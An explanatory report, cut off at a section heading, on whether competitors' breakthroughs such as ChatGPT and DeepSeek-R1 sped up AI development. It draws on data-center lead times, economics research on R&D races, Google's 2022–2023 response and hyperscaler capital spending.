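# Did rival breakthroughs speed up AI development? Measuring how companies responded to ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and later releases

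## How to tell a real speed-up from alarm

A small group of companies builds frontier models, the AI systems at or near the highest current level of general ability. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI; those in China include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These companies follow one another's work closely, and every so often one of them makes a rival breakthrough, a release that the others treat as a surprise and a threat. Talk of a race follows, and it also has consequences outside the industry, because companies and governments often cite what a competitor has just done to justify a bigger budget or a shorter safety test.

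OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Its underlying model was not much better than those OpenAI already sold to programmers, but the demand was a surprise, with a million people signing up within five days. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's best public model for step-by-step reasoning, at a small fraction of the price. Anyone could download it, and it came from China, which the United States was trying to keep short of advanced chips.

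Companies spoke of an emergency around the releases of both ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1. Google's managers declared a "code red" after ChatGPT, and American companies announced record data center budgets in the weeks around R1. Neither fact establishes whether AI improved sooner than it would have otherwise. A company can declare an emergency without changing its work, and it can make large changes for reasons unrelated to a rival.

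### Talk, reallocation, expansion, acceleration

Talk, such as a memo, an interview or a code red, takes the fewest resources. Reallocation means that a company moves existing staff, computing power or money from one project to another. Expansion means that it adds more of these than it had already planned. Acceleration means that AI capabilities arrive earlier than they would have without the rival's breakthrough, so it concerns results rather than effort.

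Any of these can occur without the others. A company that moves two hundred engineers onto a chatbot has reallocated, and if those engineers were building its next model, that model may come out later. A company that doubles its budget may find no chips for sale. When chip makers already sell everything they can produce, as in the packaging shortage of 2023, one company's expansion leaves fewer chips for others, and the industry's total doesn't change. Acceleration can also happen without alarm. DeepSeek published R1's parameters and a description of how it trained the model, and reading that description could have saved a competitor months of work even if the release hadn't alarmed it.

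An older race shows how hard the last step is to establish. In 1998 the company Celera Genomics challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project in a race to sequence the human genome. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, recounts that the project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003 and sharply stepped up its pace during 1999, and that Celera still finished a draft first, in 2000. The faster pace is better evidence of a speed-up than the new target date, which was only an announcement. But much faster sequencing machines came onto the market in the same years, and both sides bought them. The machines are a confounder, a separate cause that could have produced the same change without a rival.

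### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Acceleration is T₀ − T₁, where T₁ is the date a capability arrived and T₀ is the date it would have arrived had the rival released nothing. We can look up T₁, but every test has to estimate T₀ because nobody can observe what would have happened without the release. Measuring the effect on spending and staff also requires estimating what they would have been without it.

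For spending, the natural estimate of what a company would have done without a rival's release is what people expected the day before it. Listed companies publish guidance, which is their own forecast of spending or revenue. Financial analysts publish forecasts too, and the average of these is called the consensus. Suppose a company spent $8 billion on data centers and chips last year. Its guidance for this year was $10 billion, the consensus was $11.5 billion, and three weeks after a rival's release it announces $12 billion. Newspapers will report a 50 percent increase over last year, but the new figure is only $2 billion above guidance and $0.5 billion above consensus. If the analysts were right about what the company would have spent anyway, the rival's release accounts for at most $0.5 billion.

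Company guidance and analysts' forecasts may not show what a company would have spent without a rival's release. Many companies issue low guidance on purpose so that they can beat it. Analysts revise their forecasts within days, so a consensus figure from the week after a release already contains part of the reaction. Companies can also react before a release. DeepSeek published V3, the model on which it built R1, in late December 2024. A competitor alarmed by V3 would have changed its plans before R1 came out on 20 January 2025, so comparing its plans just before and just after R1 would show no reaction. Leaks cause the same problem. An unchanged budget does not prove that a company ignored a release, since the company may have been about to cut it.

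To judge whether a rival's release prompted a building or product, it helps to know when work on it began. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the chips, money and power going into AI, dates the start of a data center from local permits or from the first land clearing visible in satellite images. These dates tend to be late, because sharp images are sporadic and permit filings vary from place to place. Companies also choose a site, seek power and order equipment before clearing land, so the recorded start is the latest date at which they could have decided to build. Construction that began before a rival's release therefore rules out that release as the reason for the project, but construction that began afterwards is much weaker evidence that the release prompted it, since the company may already have decided to build.

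Sites also change purpose. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that Meta's Prometheus began as a conventional data center in 2017 and switched to frontier AI work in early 2025. DeepSeek-R1 could not have prompted the original project, but it may have prompted the switch, which happened within a few months of R1's release. The dates alone don't establish Meta's reasons. Outside testers' accounts can help date work on a new model, as building permits do for data centers. If testers had the model before a rival's release, the company had already trained it by then.

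Company announcements are poor evidence of when a project started or will finish. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) describe a 5-gigawatt "Data City" whose developer promised 300 megawatts for 2026, though satellite images show no sign of physical progress at the site. Oracle promised on its June 2026 earnings call to deliver a New Mexico campus in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen et al. compared that promise with the federal file on the gas pipeline the campus needs, and moved their own estimate to 2029. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells data-center forecasts and has an interest in making other forecasts look careless, but the filings are public and are better evidence of dates than an earnings call.

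Another approach compares companies that the rival threatened with companies that it did not. Chatbots threaten search advertising more than phone sales. If a search company raises its spending by 40 percent after ChatGPT and a phone maker raises its own by 30 percent, the 30 points they share presumably have a common cause, such as better chips or easier credit. The remaining ten points are the estimate of the rival's effect. The phone maker should resemble the search company in everything except its exposure to chatbots, but there are so few companies of this size that no such match exists. If the phone maker also raised its spending because of ChatGPT, the estimate is too low.

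A trend break, meaning a lasting change in a growth rate, would be the most direct sign of acceleration, but it is very hard to detect in a short series. Epoch AI tracks which AI data center has the most computing capacity, and since August 2024 that record has doubled about every seven months. If some event permanently cut the doubling time to six months, the record a year later would be 4 times its starting level instead of 3.3 times, a difference of about 22 percent. Yet individual records in the series have beaten their predecessors by anywhere from 4 to 100 percent, and one site opening three months early would put the record about 35 percent above the old trend until the trend caught up. A year of data therefore could not distinguish a lasting acceleration from this kind of variation. The series also begins twenty months after ChatGPT's release and only five months before R1's, so it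 has no data from before the first and very little from before the second.

Internal documents can help show a company's motives, which numbers cannot. Lawsuits and leaks sometimes reveal memos in which managers give their reasons. But a manager who wants more computers has a strong incentive to cite a competitor, and the memos that become public are seldom a representative sample. Public statements are even less reliable. An executive facing anxious shareholders may claim a bold response to a rival or, to avoid looking rattled, insist that the plan was already in place. An executive asked about a shortened safety test will prefer to say that rivals played no part in the decision.

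Economists often measure a reaction within a short event window, a few days around the event, to keep out other news. DeepSeek-R1 came out on the day of a presidential inauguration and one day before OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a data-center venture of up to $500 billion, so even a two-day window includes all three events. Share prices move within such a window, but hiring and construction take months, and a window long enough to measure them also includes many other events that could affect them.

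If a study counts a release as a rival breakthrough only when competitors visibly reacted to it, every breakthrough on its list will have a reaction, and no one can use the list to estimate how often releases change what competitors do. The study should also include releases that got little or no reaction, as well as budget increases and hurried launches that didn't follow a rival's release.

### How long chips and buildings take

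Lead time, the delay between a decision to buy or build something and its being usable, is the one check that requires no guess about motives. It can only rule responses out. Epoch AI has estimated lead times for different scales of spending, using figures that run to mid-2025:

| What the developer needs | Spending on computing power at which it becomes the main constraint | Lead time | Why it takes that long |
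|---|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | About zero | The chips are already running in someone else's data center |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year | Negotiation with the supplier, then a queue for delivery |
| A new data center | About $3 billion | 1–2 years | The building, power supply and cooling must be in place before the chips can run |
| A very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years | A gigawatt or more of power; campuses go up in phases |
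| A major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years | 12–18 months' wait for machines, mostly from the Dutch maker ASML, then installation and tuning |
| A new cutting-edge chip factory | About $300 billion | 4–5 years | Some three years of construction, plus permits |

Renting chips is quick. A customer of Google's cloud service, for instance, can reserve them between six hours and three days ahead. But renting works only up to a few thousand chips. Developers who need more tend to buy them, and Meta waited six months when it added 10,000 chips to one of its research clusters. Hundreds of thousands of chips often require a new data center. Epoch's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year. Its estimates are rough, and those for very large data centers are not quite consistent. Its table gives 2–3 years, while its explanation gives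 1–3 on the ground that builders can work on several halls at once.

Power has since become the slowest item. Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026), citing a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, puts the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, which is longer than the building takes. Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026) reports that utilities may need years to connect a site to the grid. Developers have adapted by ordering early. Chevron, for example, ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with their electricity. Early orders make it harder to date a company's response to a rival. A deal announced the week after a rival's release may rest on equipment ordered two years before, and a company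 with turbines and transformers already on order can react faster than the averages suggest.

Measured build times fit the table fairly well. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the time from the start of construction to a full gigawatt of power at 1 to 3.6 years, although none of the tracked sites had reached a gigawatt by November 2025 and the figures were partly forecasts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, updated in November 2026, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Knuhtsen and colleagues say it can take more than four years, but they count from the purchase of the land to delivery. Anyone testing a claimed response needs to measure from the decision to build, which usually falls between buying the land and clearing it.

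Some of the 2025 forecasts can now be checked. Epoch expected the first phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in March 2026. Its later table lists no working AI chips there in late January and the equivalent of 450,000 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023, by mid-April. Colossus 2, xAI's second site in Memphis, went less smoothly. Epoch had expected it to pass a gigawatt in February 2026, twelve months after construction began, and to reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents within the year. In April it had 560,000, and Epoch projected 1.1 million for July. These figures measure computing power, not megawatts, so they don't show when the site passed a gigawatt, but xAI, which has the best reputation for building quickly, seems to have run some months behind its own schedule.

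That reputation comes from the first Colossus. NVIDIA (2024) reported that it and xAI built the facility, with 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and that training began 19 days after the first rack of chips arrived. These are the builders' own figures. xAI had reportedly heard an estimate of two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. It was faster partly because it used an existing building, which the investment firm BOND identifies as a former Electrolux factory. Colossus 2 then took six months to reach 200 megawatts, compared with about 15 months for similar clusters at Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*.

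So a company can open a large data center within six months of deciding to, if it already has a shell, a source of power and a place in the chip queue. Others that have tried to build as fast have found it difficult. Knuhtsen and colleagues follow a New Jersey project for the cloud company Nebius whose developer planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts in four months but needed ten or eleven, because suppliers ran late and the electrical and cooling work took far longer than the walls. How common such delays are is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports satellite evidence of delays that the companies deny, while Knuhtsen and colleagues, arguing against a similar claim, say that their forecast for data centers the hyperscalers build themselves moved by only about 1 percent in six months. (Hyperscalers are the few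 companies that run the largest data centers, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.) A delay can also make a site look like a response to a rival's release, when the company had planned the site long before the release and meant to open it earlier.

### An invented example

Suppose a rival releases a startling model on day 0. A competitor launches a chatbot on day 20, raises its budget on day 30, receives a large shipment of chips on day 60 and opens a data center on day 300. A journalist writing a year later could describe all four events as reactions to the rival's model.

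The chatbot's release could be a response to the rival, but the model must have existed already, because twenty days is too short to train and test a frontier model from scratch. The rival can have changed only when or whether the public got it. Outside testers could help to establish which. If they had been examining the model since day −40 and expected a launch around day 25, the rival's release brought the launch forward by about five days. If the company had shelved the model for good, the rival's release led to a product that would otherwise never have appeared, though it did not advance the underlying capability.

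The budget could also be a response, so it needs to be compared with guidance and consensus from before day 0. Companies report quarterly results on dates fixed long in advance, and if day 30 was one of those dates, a new figure would have come out that day whatever the rival did. Even a real increase would take time to matter. On Epoch's figure of one to two years, a new data center funded on day 30 would provide computing power from about day 400 at the earliest, and a model trained there would come months later.

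Chips that arrive 60 days after a rival's release are almost certainly not a response to it. If delivery takes half a year, the company ordered them about 120 days before the release. It could have got chips faster by renting them, paying another customer to give up its place in the queue, or taking them from another division. Renting increases the company's own supply, but not the industry's if the chips were already running for somebody else.

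A data center that opens on day 300 is hard to classify. An ordinary project takes at least a year, so it would have begun before the rival's release on day 0. But the first Colossus took less than half of 300 days. If records show a lease signed on day 40 for an empty factory with power already connected, the project could be a response, and the next step is to look for a memo or contract that gives a reason. If satellite images from day −100 show digging at the site, the decision to build came before the release, and the rival could have influenced only the pace of later work or the choice of what to run there.

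None of these four events alone shows acceleration. To show it, someone has to estimate when the company's next model would have arrived without the scare and compare that with when it did arrive.

### What economists found in drug research and disk drives

Economists have asked the same question about other industries, with better data than anyone outside the AI companies has today. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined whether drug companies spend more on research when their competitors do. Ten large firms, five American and five European, gave them confidential records covering twenty years. Together the firms did about a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records broke spending down by narrow research programme, such as one class of blood-pressure drug, so the economists could compare firms doing the same kind of research.

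Their main difficulty was telling rivalry apart from a shared response to new science. When a university laboratory discovers a new biological pathway, every drug firm may start work on it at once, which looks exactly like firms reacting to one another. Cockburn explains their solution in a chapter of Sussex and Marchant's *Risk and Return in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (1999). For each year, they identified the hundred most cited papers in the life sciences and treated each as a shock to the whole industry. Then they tested whether a firm's spending still moved with its competitors' spending after accounting for these shocks, demand and the firm's own past.

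Drug firms hardly responded to their rivals' research spending. The previous year's spending was almost the only predictor of how much a firm spent on a programme, though its sales in that class of drugs had a small effect. The 1994 paper calls the remaining link between firms' investments weak, and Cockburn's later chapter reports no correlation with the level of competitors' investment. Knowledge did spread between firms. A firm whose competitors were 10 percent more productive than average, measured by important patents per research dollar, was about 2 percent more productive. Competitors' successes made a firm's own research more fruitful, which is the opposite of what one would expect in a simple race for a single prize.

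Cockburn acknowledges that ten firms make a small sample and that the study covers only drug discovery, not development, where firms may behave differently. The missing correlation might also hide a race that some firms had already given up. The result may not carry over to AI, because drug programmes run on smooth budgets for three to five years, unlike AI spending since 2022. The method carries over better. Researchers can start from last year's spending and the news that everyone received, and attribute to the rival only the spending that those don't explain.

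Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, got a different answer from disk drive makers, finding that firms trailing the leader innovated more. Disk drives suit this kind of study because firms competed on one visible measure. According to the forum post *Is AI like disk drives?*, the firm with the highest storage density could take customers from all the others. Lerner's result held after controlling for technological opportunity, shortage of finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where there were many new entrants, and among firms that made drives for their own computers. The latter is a comparison of more and less exposed firms, since a company that is its own customer has less to fear from a better drive elsewhere.

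Still, a trailing firm may innovate more without reacting to anything in particular. Igami, who studied the same industry from 1981 to 1998, attributes at least half of the gap in timing between established firms and newcomers to the established firms' reluctance to undercut their own products. If he is right, the pattern would appear even if no release had alarmed anybody. Lerner's finding concerns a lasting difference between leaders and followers, so it is only indirect evidence of how firms respond in the weeks after a shock.

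Broader studies tend to support imitation. Machokoto and colleagues studied 4,545 American firms from 1968 to 2018 and find that a company's innovation follows that of its peers, more closely where competition is stiffer. In samples that wide, it is much harder to separate imitation from firms' responses to a common trigger. Gilbert's survey of decades of research on competition and innovation describes how apparent effects of market structure shrank or disappeared once economists controlled for technological opportunity, meaning how ripe each field was for progress at the time.

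## Google after ChatGPT, 2022–2023: staff and products

Google had more to fear from ChatGPT than most companies because it earned most of its money from advertising beside search results, and a chatbot that answered questions directly could draw people away from search. Google also already had its own chatbots, which it had kept mostly inside the company. Judging its response therefore means separating work it began after ChatGPT from existing work whose release it sped up.

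### The chatbots Google had held back

Google announced LaMDA, a language model trained on dialogue, in May 2021, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). An engineer who talked with LaMDA inside the company in 2022 came to think it was sentient. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, has since called that system an early version of ChatGPT, according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. Google also let a few outsiders use LaMDA. In May 2022 it launched AI Test Kitchen, an experimental app for trying the model, and it invited several novelists to test a writing assistant built on LaMDA.

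Google had already explained why it was going no further. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press in November 2022 that it would not be responsible for Google to let people produce text and images in bulk without controls, "not at this stage". O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, dates the interview to four weeks before ChatGPT's release, so Google did not come up with this reason afterwards. At a staff meeting in December, executives warned that releasing LaMDA too quickly could damage the company's reputation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*. Pichai was already less cautious at the same meeting. Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast* (2022) quotes his prediction that 2023 would be a "point of inflection" for AI in conversation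 and search.

Pichai later attributed Google's caution to the model's quality. In an April 2026 interview that PPC Land summarised, he said the internal version of LaMDA was "a lot more toxic" than the public one. Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* adds that the model had received too little training from human ratings of its answers, a standard way of making a chatbot safer and more accurate. Google also had a commercial reason to hold back. O'Brien points out that it depended on search advertising and had less to gain from chatbots than Microsoft, which sells office software. The established disk-drive makers that Igami studied had held back for a similar reason.

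### The "code red"

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". *A New Chat Bot Is a 'Code Red' for Google's Search Business* (Grant and Metz, 2022) compared this to pulling the fire alarm. The newspaper had obtained internal memos and audio of a meeting, according to ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT*. Google had reassigned teams from research, from trust and safety (the staff who guard against harmful uses of its products) and from other departments. They were to help develop and release AI prototypes and products until the company's conference in May. The memos and recording are good evidence that managers gave these orders, but the number of people who moved is not publicly known.

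In a second report, published on 20 January 2023 and reprinted by the Deccan Herald, the New York Times wrote that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had returned for several meetings about the chatbot threat. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. The report drew on a slide presentation and two unnamed people. The slides are good evidence of Google's plans in January but not of its plans in November 2022, so they don't show how many of the products Google added because of ChatGPT.

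The January report also attributed the code red to Pichai. Pichai denied this on 31 March in Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times podcast interview: "I did not issue a code red". Pichai said other people had probably sent emails using the phrase, and acknowledged asking teams to move with urgency. The denial contradicts the January report but not the December one, which attributed the code red to "Google's management". It has had little effect on later coverage. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, an article about OpenAI's emergency three years later, still attributes Google's code red to Pichai.

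The best evidence of how Google staff responded to ChatGPT is a memo quoted in CNBC's *Google is asking employees to test potential ChatGPT competitors* on 31 January 2023. According to the memo, managers had asked the LaMDA team to prioritise a response to ChatGPT over other projects "in the short term". Its writer also advised some employees to skip unrelated meetings. The memo dates from the time, attributes the change to ChatGPT, and was written to instruct staff rather than reassure shareholders, but it covers only one team.

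The evidence that Google mobilised the whole company is weaker. Unnamed employees told Bloomberg that Google wanted to add generative AI (AI that produces text or images) within months to every major product with more than a billion users. One described the effort as throwing spaghetti at the wall. Google replied that it had mainly encouraged staff to test its AI products internally and that most employees were spending no extra time on AI, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT success unsettles Google*. Both accounts could be true if Google moved some teams entirely to AI and left most others on their existing work.

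### New work, early launches and new names

| Item | What existed before ChatGPT | Most likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| Products for the May 2023 conference | Probably plans for many of them | Mostly existing projects, some with higher priority |
| "Atlas", a project in the cloud unit | LaMDA | Unclear, possibly a new name for an existing plan |
| "Apprentice Bard", tested by January 2023 | LaMDA and an older internal chatbot, Meena | New product work on a finished model |
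| Bard, announced on 6 February 2023 | LaMDA | Early launch, with Apprentice Bard renamed |
| Chatbot features in search | Language models already used in search | New product work |
| Google DeepMind, formed in April 2023 | Google Brain and DeepMind | Reorganisation of existing staff |
| Gemini, released in December 2023 | Earlier large models, including LaMDA and PaLM | New model |

The conference products are the clearest case of plans that probably predated the alarm. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a council of senior executives met to review products due in May, according to slides the New York Times saw. That is very little time for a company of Google's size to plan a product line. The list included a third version of AI Test Kitchen, a wallpaper maker for Google's phones, a green-screen tool for YouTube and an application that displayed shoes in 3D. None of these looks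 like a response to a chatbot. An image generator on the same list may have gained priority, since Google had also told employees to build rivals to DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. But the conference is annual, so Google would have had something to show there anyway.

Atlas is harder to classify. CNBC described it as a "code red" effort to respond to ChatGPT but gave no details of the product. In the recorded December meeting, executives had said they intended to offer LaMDA to outside customers as a cloud service. If Atlas was that service, Google may have named it and set a deadline for it because of ChatGPT, but this is a guess.

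Apprentice Bard was a chat window on top of LaMDA. Employees typed in questions and rated the answers, which improved noticeably within weeks. They also compared LaMDA with ChatGPT. One test was a riddle about a room with three women, two of whom had just given birth, and the two fathers. LaMDA correctly counted seven people, while ChatGPT left out the babies and answered five. Employees chose the examples, so they are a poor benchmark, but they suggest Google's model was not hopelessly behind.

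### How much earlier Bard came out

Pichai (2023) announced Bard in *An important next step on our AI journey* on 6 February, 68 days after ChatGPT's release. Only "trusted testers" could use it at first. The public could sign up from 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Google ran Bard on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. On Hard Fork, Pichai compared releasing Bard to entering a souped-up Honda Civic in a race with more powerful cars, and promised an upgrade to the stronger PaLM models within days. Google therefore had better models than the one it released, so a lack of research was not what limited Bard.

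Pichai has twice guessed when Google would have launched a chatbot without ChatGPT. In October 2025 he said "maybe a few months down the line", according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In April 2026 he said about nine months, The Mainstream reports. If he was counting from ChatGPT's release, nine months would put the launch at the end of August 2023, so ChatGPT brought Bard, Google's public chatbot, forward by about five months. If "a few months" meant six, ChatGPT brought it forward by about ten weeks. If it meant three, Google would have launched at the end of February, three weeks before Bard actually opened, so ChatGPT did not speed up the launch.

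These recollections date from three years later and come from someone with an interest in showing that Google was close behind. Ghahramani's interview is better evidence because it came before the event, and it points to a longer wait. The third version of AI Test Kitchen does too, since it suggests that Google's next planned step was another limited trial. ChatGPT probably brought forward the public's access to a Google chatbot by several months, but the underlying model had existed since 2021.

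### Changes to risk review

Google could launch sooner partly because it changed how it judged whether a product was ready. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation, draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. Google scored each product on several measures of readiness. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the company's AI principles group that some compromises might be necessary. She said child safety still required a score of 100 percent, but for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough. Employees also said that leaders expected the public to be more forgiving if Google called its new products "experiments".

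According to slides reviewed by the New York Times for its January 2023 report, Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept. It set up a fast-track review called the "Green Lane", which pushed the staff who check products for fairness and ethics to approve AI projects more quickly, and it wanted development teams to conduct some reviews themselves. Google prioritized accuracy and safety for chatbot search, but for other products it would try to curb toxic or false output rather than prevent it, for example by blocking certain words.

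Employees tested Bard before its launch. One wrote that its instructions for landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and in February another posted a plea not to launch it, which nearly 7,000 people viewed. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that in March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation by members of the governance team, who had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai instead described adding to the reviewers' list of risks and passing the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards.

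Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in the teams that apply its principles. On Hard Fork, Pichai described the Green Lane as a way to remove bottlenecks in a large company and said that some products could have come out earlier if Google had not taken its time. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Even so, the changes to review are probably the clearest break from earlier policy in this case. Gennai proposed the lower threshold within weeks of ChatGPT's release, whereas work on LaMDA and the conference products had begun before it.

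### Fewer employees, not more

Alphabet announced on 20 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT came out, that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 6 percent of its workforce. Pichai told employees that the cuts would align people and roles with the company's highest priorities, which suggests that Alphabet was reallocating staff even as it shrank.

The cuts resulted mainly from a hiring spree during the pandemic and a slowing economy, so they do not measure Google's reaction to ChatGPT. A company-wide total can also hide growth in particular teams. But if Google hired for AI while cutting more jobs elsewhere, it was still reallocating staff. The responsible AI team lost at least three people in the cuts, including its head of governance and programs, as the number of products to review was rising. Google might have added computing power instead of staff, but Alphabet's flat capital spending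 in 2023 gives little sign of that.

### Why OpenAI launched ChatGPT when it did

Fear of rivals may also have prompted the release of ChatGPT itself, or at least its timing. A New York Times column by Kevin Roose, reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Tony, 2023), describes how the launch came about. OpenAI had spent 2022 preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model, and planned to release it in early 2023 along with a few chatbots. In mid-November, executives suddenly told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks. Some executives worried that other companies would upstage OpenAI by releasing chatbots before GPT-4. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot that ran on an older model, and it came out as ChatGPT thirteen days later.

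Roose relied on unnamed people with knowledge of OpenAI, including three for the original GPT-4 plan, and OpenAI declined to comment. His account of the hurry is more convincing than his account of the motive. Many employees would have known about an order to launch in two weeks, but fewer would have known the reason for it. He attributes the worry about rivals only to some executives, and he reports another motive, collecting user feedback that could improve GPT-4. He also doesn't name the rivals. If Google was one of them, OpenAI was rushing to beat a launch that, according to Ghahramani, Google was not planning.

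OpenAI's GPT-4 plan matters more than the motive for estimating what Google would have done otherwise. If OpenAI had kept to the plan and waited for GPT-4, the public would have received a better chatbot in early 2023, and Google would probably have been alarmed a few months later than it was. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a week before Bard opened. Pichai's nine-month figure applies only if no rival had released a chatbot at all, which was never very likely. Compared with waiting for GPT-4, launching ChatGPT in November can hardly have brought Bard forward by more than about three and a half months, unless Google would have reacted more slowly to a later, stronger shock.

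### The merger and Gemini

In April 2023 Google combined its two large AI research organisations, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, as Google DeepMind. According to PPC Land (2026), Pichai described the merger in May 2026 as part of a structural response to ChatGPT. By this account, Google had the technology but could not move fast enough, and joining the two groups was like merging Stanford and MIT into one department. Pichai also began to run weekly reviews of every AI product before release. The merger was a new decision, and ChatGPT probably contributed to it, but it put existing researchers under one management without adding any. It could have sped up research by ending duplicated work, or slowed it while people settled who was in charge. No one has published a measurement of either effect.

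Gemini, the first major model from the combined organisation, came out on 6 December 2023, just over a year after ChatGPT. That is long enough to plan and train a large model, so ChatGPT could have prompted it. But Google had announced LaMDA in 2021 and PaLM in 2022, so a new large model in 2023 would have been unsurprising even without ChatGPT. Google's schedule from before ChatGPT could show whether Gemini came early, but it isn't public. Google also built Gemini from the start to handle images and sound as well as text. Pichai said in the April 2026 interview that this cost more at the outset, which counts against a simple rush to catch up.

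The code red may have helped research by giving Google's engineers better access to the company's most advanced models. A former employee told Bloomberg that engineers could have trouble getting that access beforehand. However, the LaMDA team had to put other projects aside, and Google became less willing to publish. Researchers working on language models faced stricter rules from December 2022, and one recalled repeated, intense reviews by senior staff before a paper could be published, according to *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. Google moved staff within weeks and probably released a chatbot months early, but there is no dated evidence that a research advance came sooner as a result. Google's secrecy may have delayed advances elsewhere, if AI companies learn from one another as the drug firms Cockburn and Henderson studied did.

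## Capital spending and chip orders in 2023

Google could move staff to chatbots within weeks and at little cost, but buying chips and building data centers costs billions of dollars. Such spending on long-lived assets is called capital expenditure, or capex. In 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft raised its capex by 45 percent, Google hardly changed its capex, and Amazon and Meta cut theirs. Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and supplied its computing power, so the one large increase came from OpenAI's partner rather than from a rival that ChatGPT threatened.

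### Who spent more

*Follow the CAPEX*, a February 2024 review by the technology blog Platformonomics, compares capital spending by the three big cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Together they spent about $127 billion in 2023, the same as in 2022. With Meta included, which spends nearly as much but doesn't sell cloud services, the combined total fell slightly from 2022 to 2023.

| Company | 2022, $ billion | 2023, $ billion | Change |
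|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | +45% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31.5 | 32.3 | +2% |
| Amazon | 67.1 | 53.7 | −20% |
| *Amazon's cloud unit, AWS, alone* | 27.6 | 24.8 | −10% |
| Meta | 32.0 | 28.1 | −12% |
| Four companies together | 159.0 | 155.3 | −2% |

The 2022 figures for Amazon and AWS are approximate because they are calculated backwards from Platformonomics' growth rates. The Alphabet and Meta figures match the companies' own accounts. Alphabet (2024) reported buying $31.5 billion of property and equipment in 2022 and $32.3 billion in 2023. Meta (2024) reported capex of $28.1 billion for 2023, and its cash-flow table gives $32.0 billion for 2022 using the same definition.

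The companies define capex differently. Microsoft includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accounting rules treat much like purchases. On its earnings call of 24 January 2023, Microsoft (2023) reported capex of $6.8 billion for the last quarter of 2022, including these leases, and $6.3 billion in cash paid for property and equipment. Meta adds only its repayments on such leases, and Alphabet counts only purchases. These differences probably explain why published totals differ by a few billion dollars. The investment company Vanguard reports that hyperscaler capex fell from $159 billion to $154 billion, and *Webscale Market Review, 4Q24* reports a 3 percent fall for a wider group that includes Baidu and Fujitsu. The published totals all show that capex was flat or slightly down in 2023.

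A bigger problem is that capex covers much more than AI. The totals include offices, warehouses, delivery vehicles and self-driving cars, and Platformonomics estimates that only about $80 billion of the $127 billion went to cloud infrastructure. Amazon distorts the total most. In 2021 it spent $73.7 billion, doubling its warehouse network and building a delivery network the size of UPS's just as the pandemic boom in online shopping was ending. It then cut back for two years, and nearly $11 billion of the roughly $13 billion it cut in 2023 came from outside AWS.

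Capital spending by the hyperscalers then rose 56 percent in 2024, to $241 billion, according to Vanguard. Alphabet spent $52.5 billion, up 63 percent, according to S&P Global (2025). Platformonomics (2025) reports that Amazon spent $83.0 billion, up 57 percent, including $53.3 billion for AWS, more than double the 2023 amount. It also reports that Meta's spending rose 40 percent to $39.2 billion.

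### Microsoft's reasons for backing OpenAI

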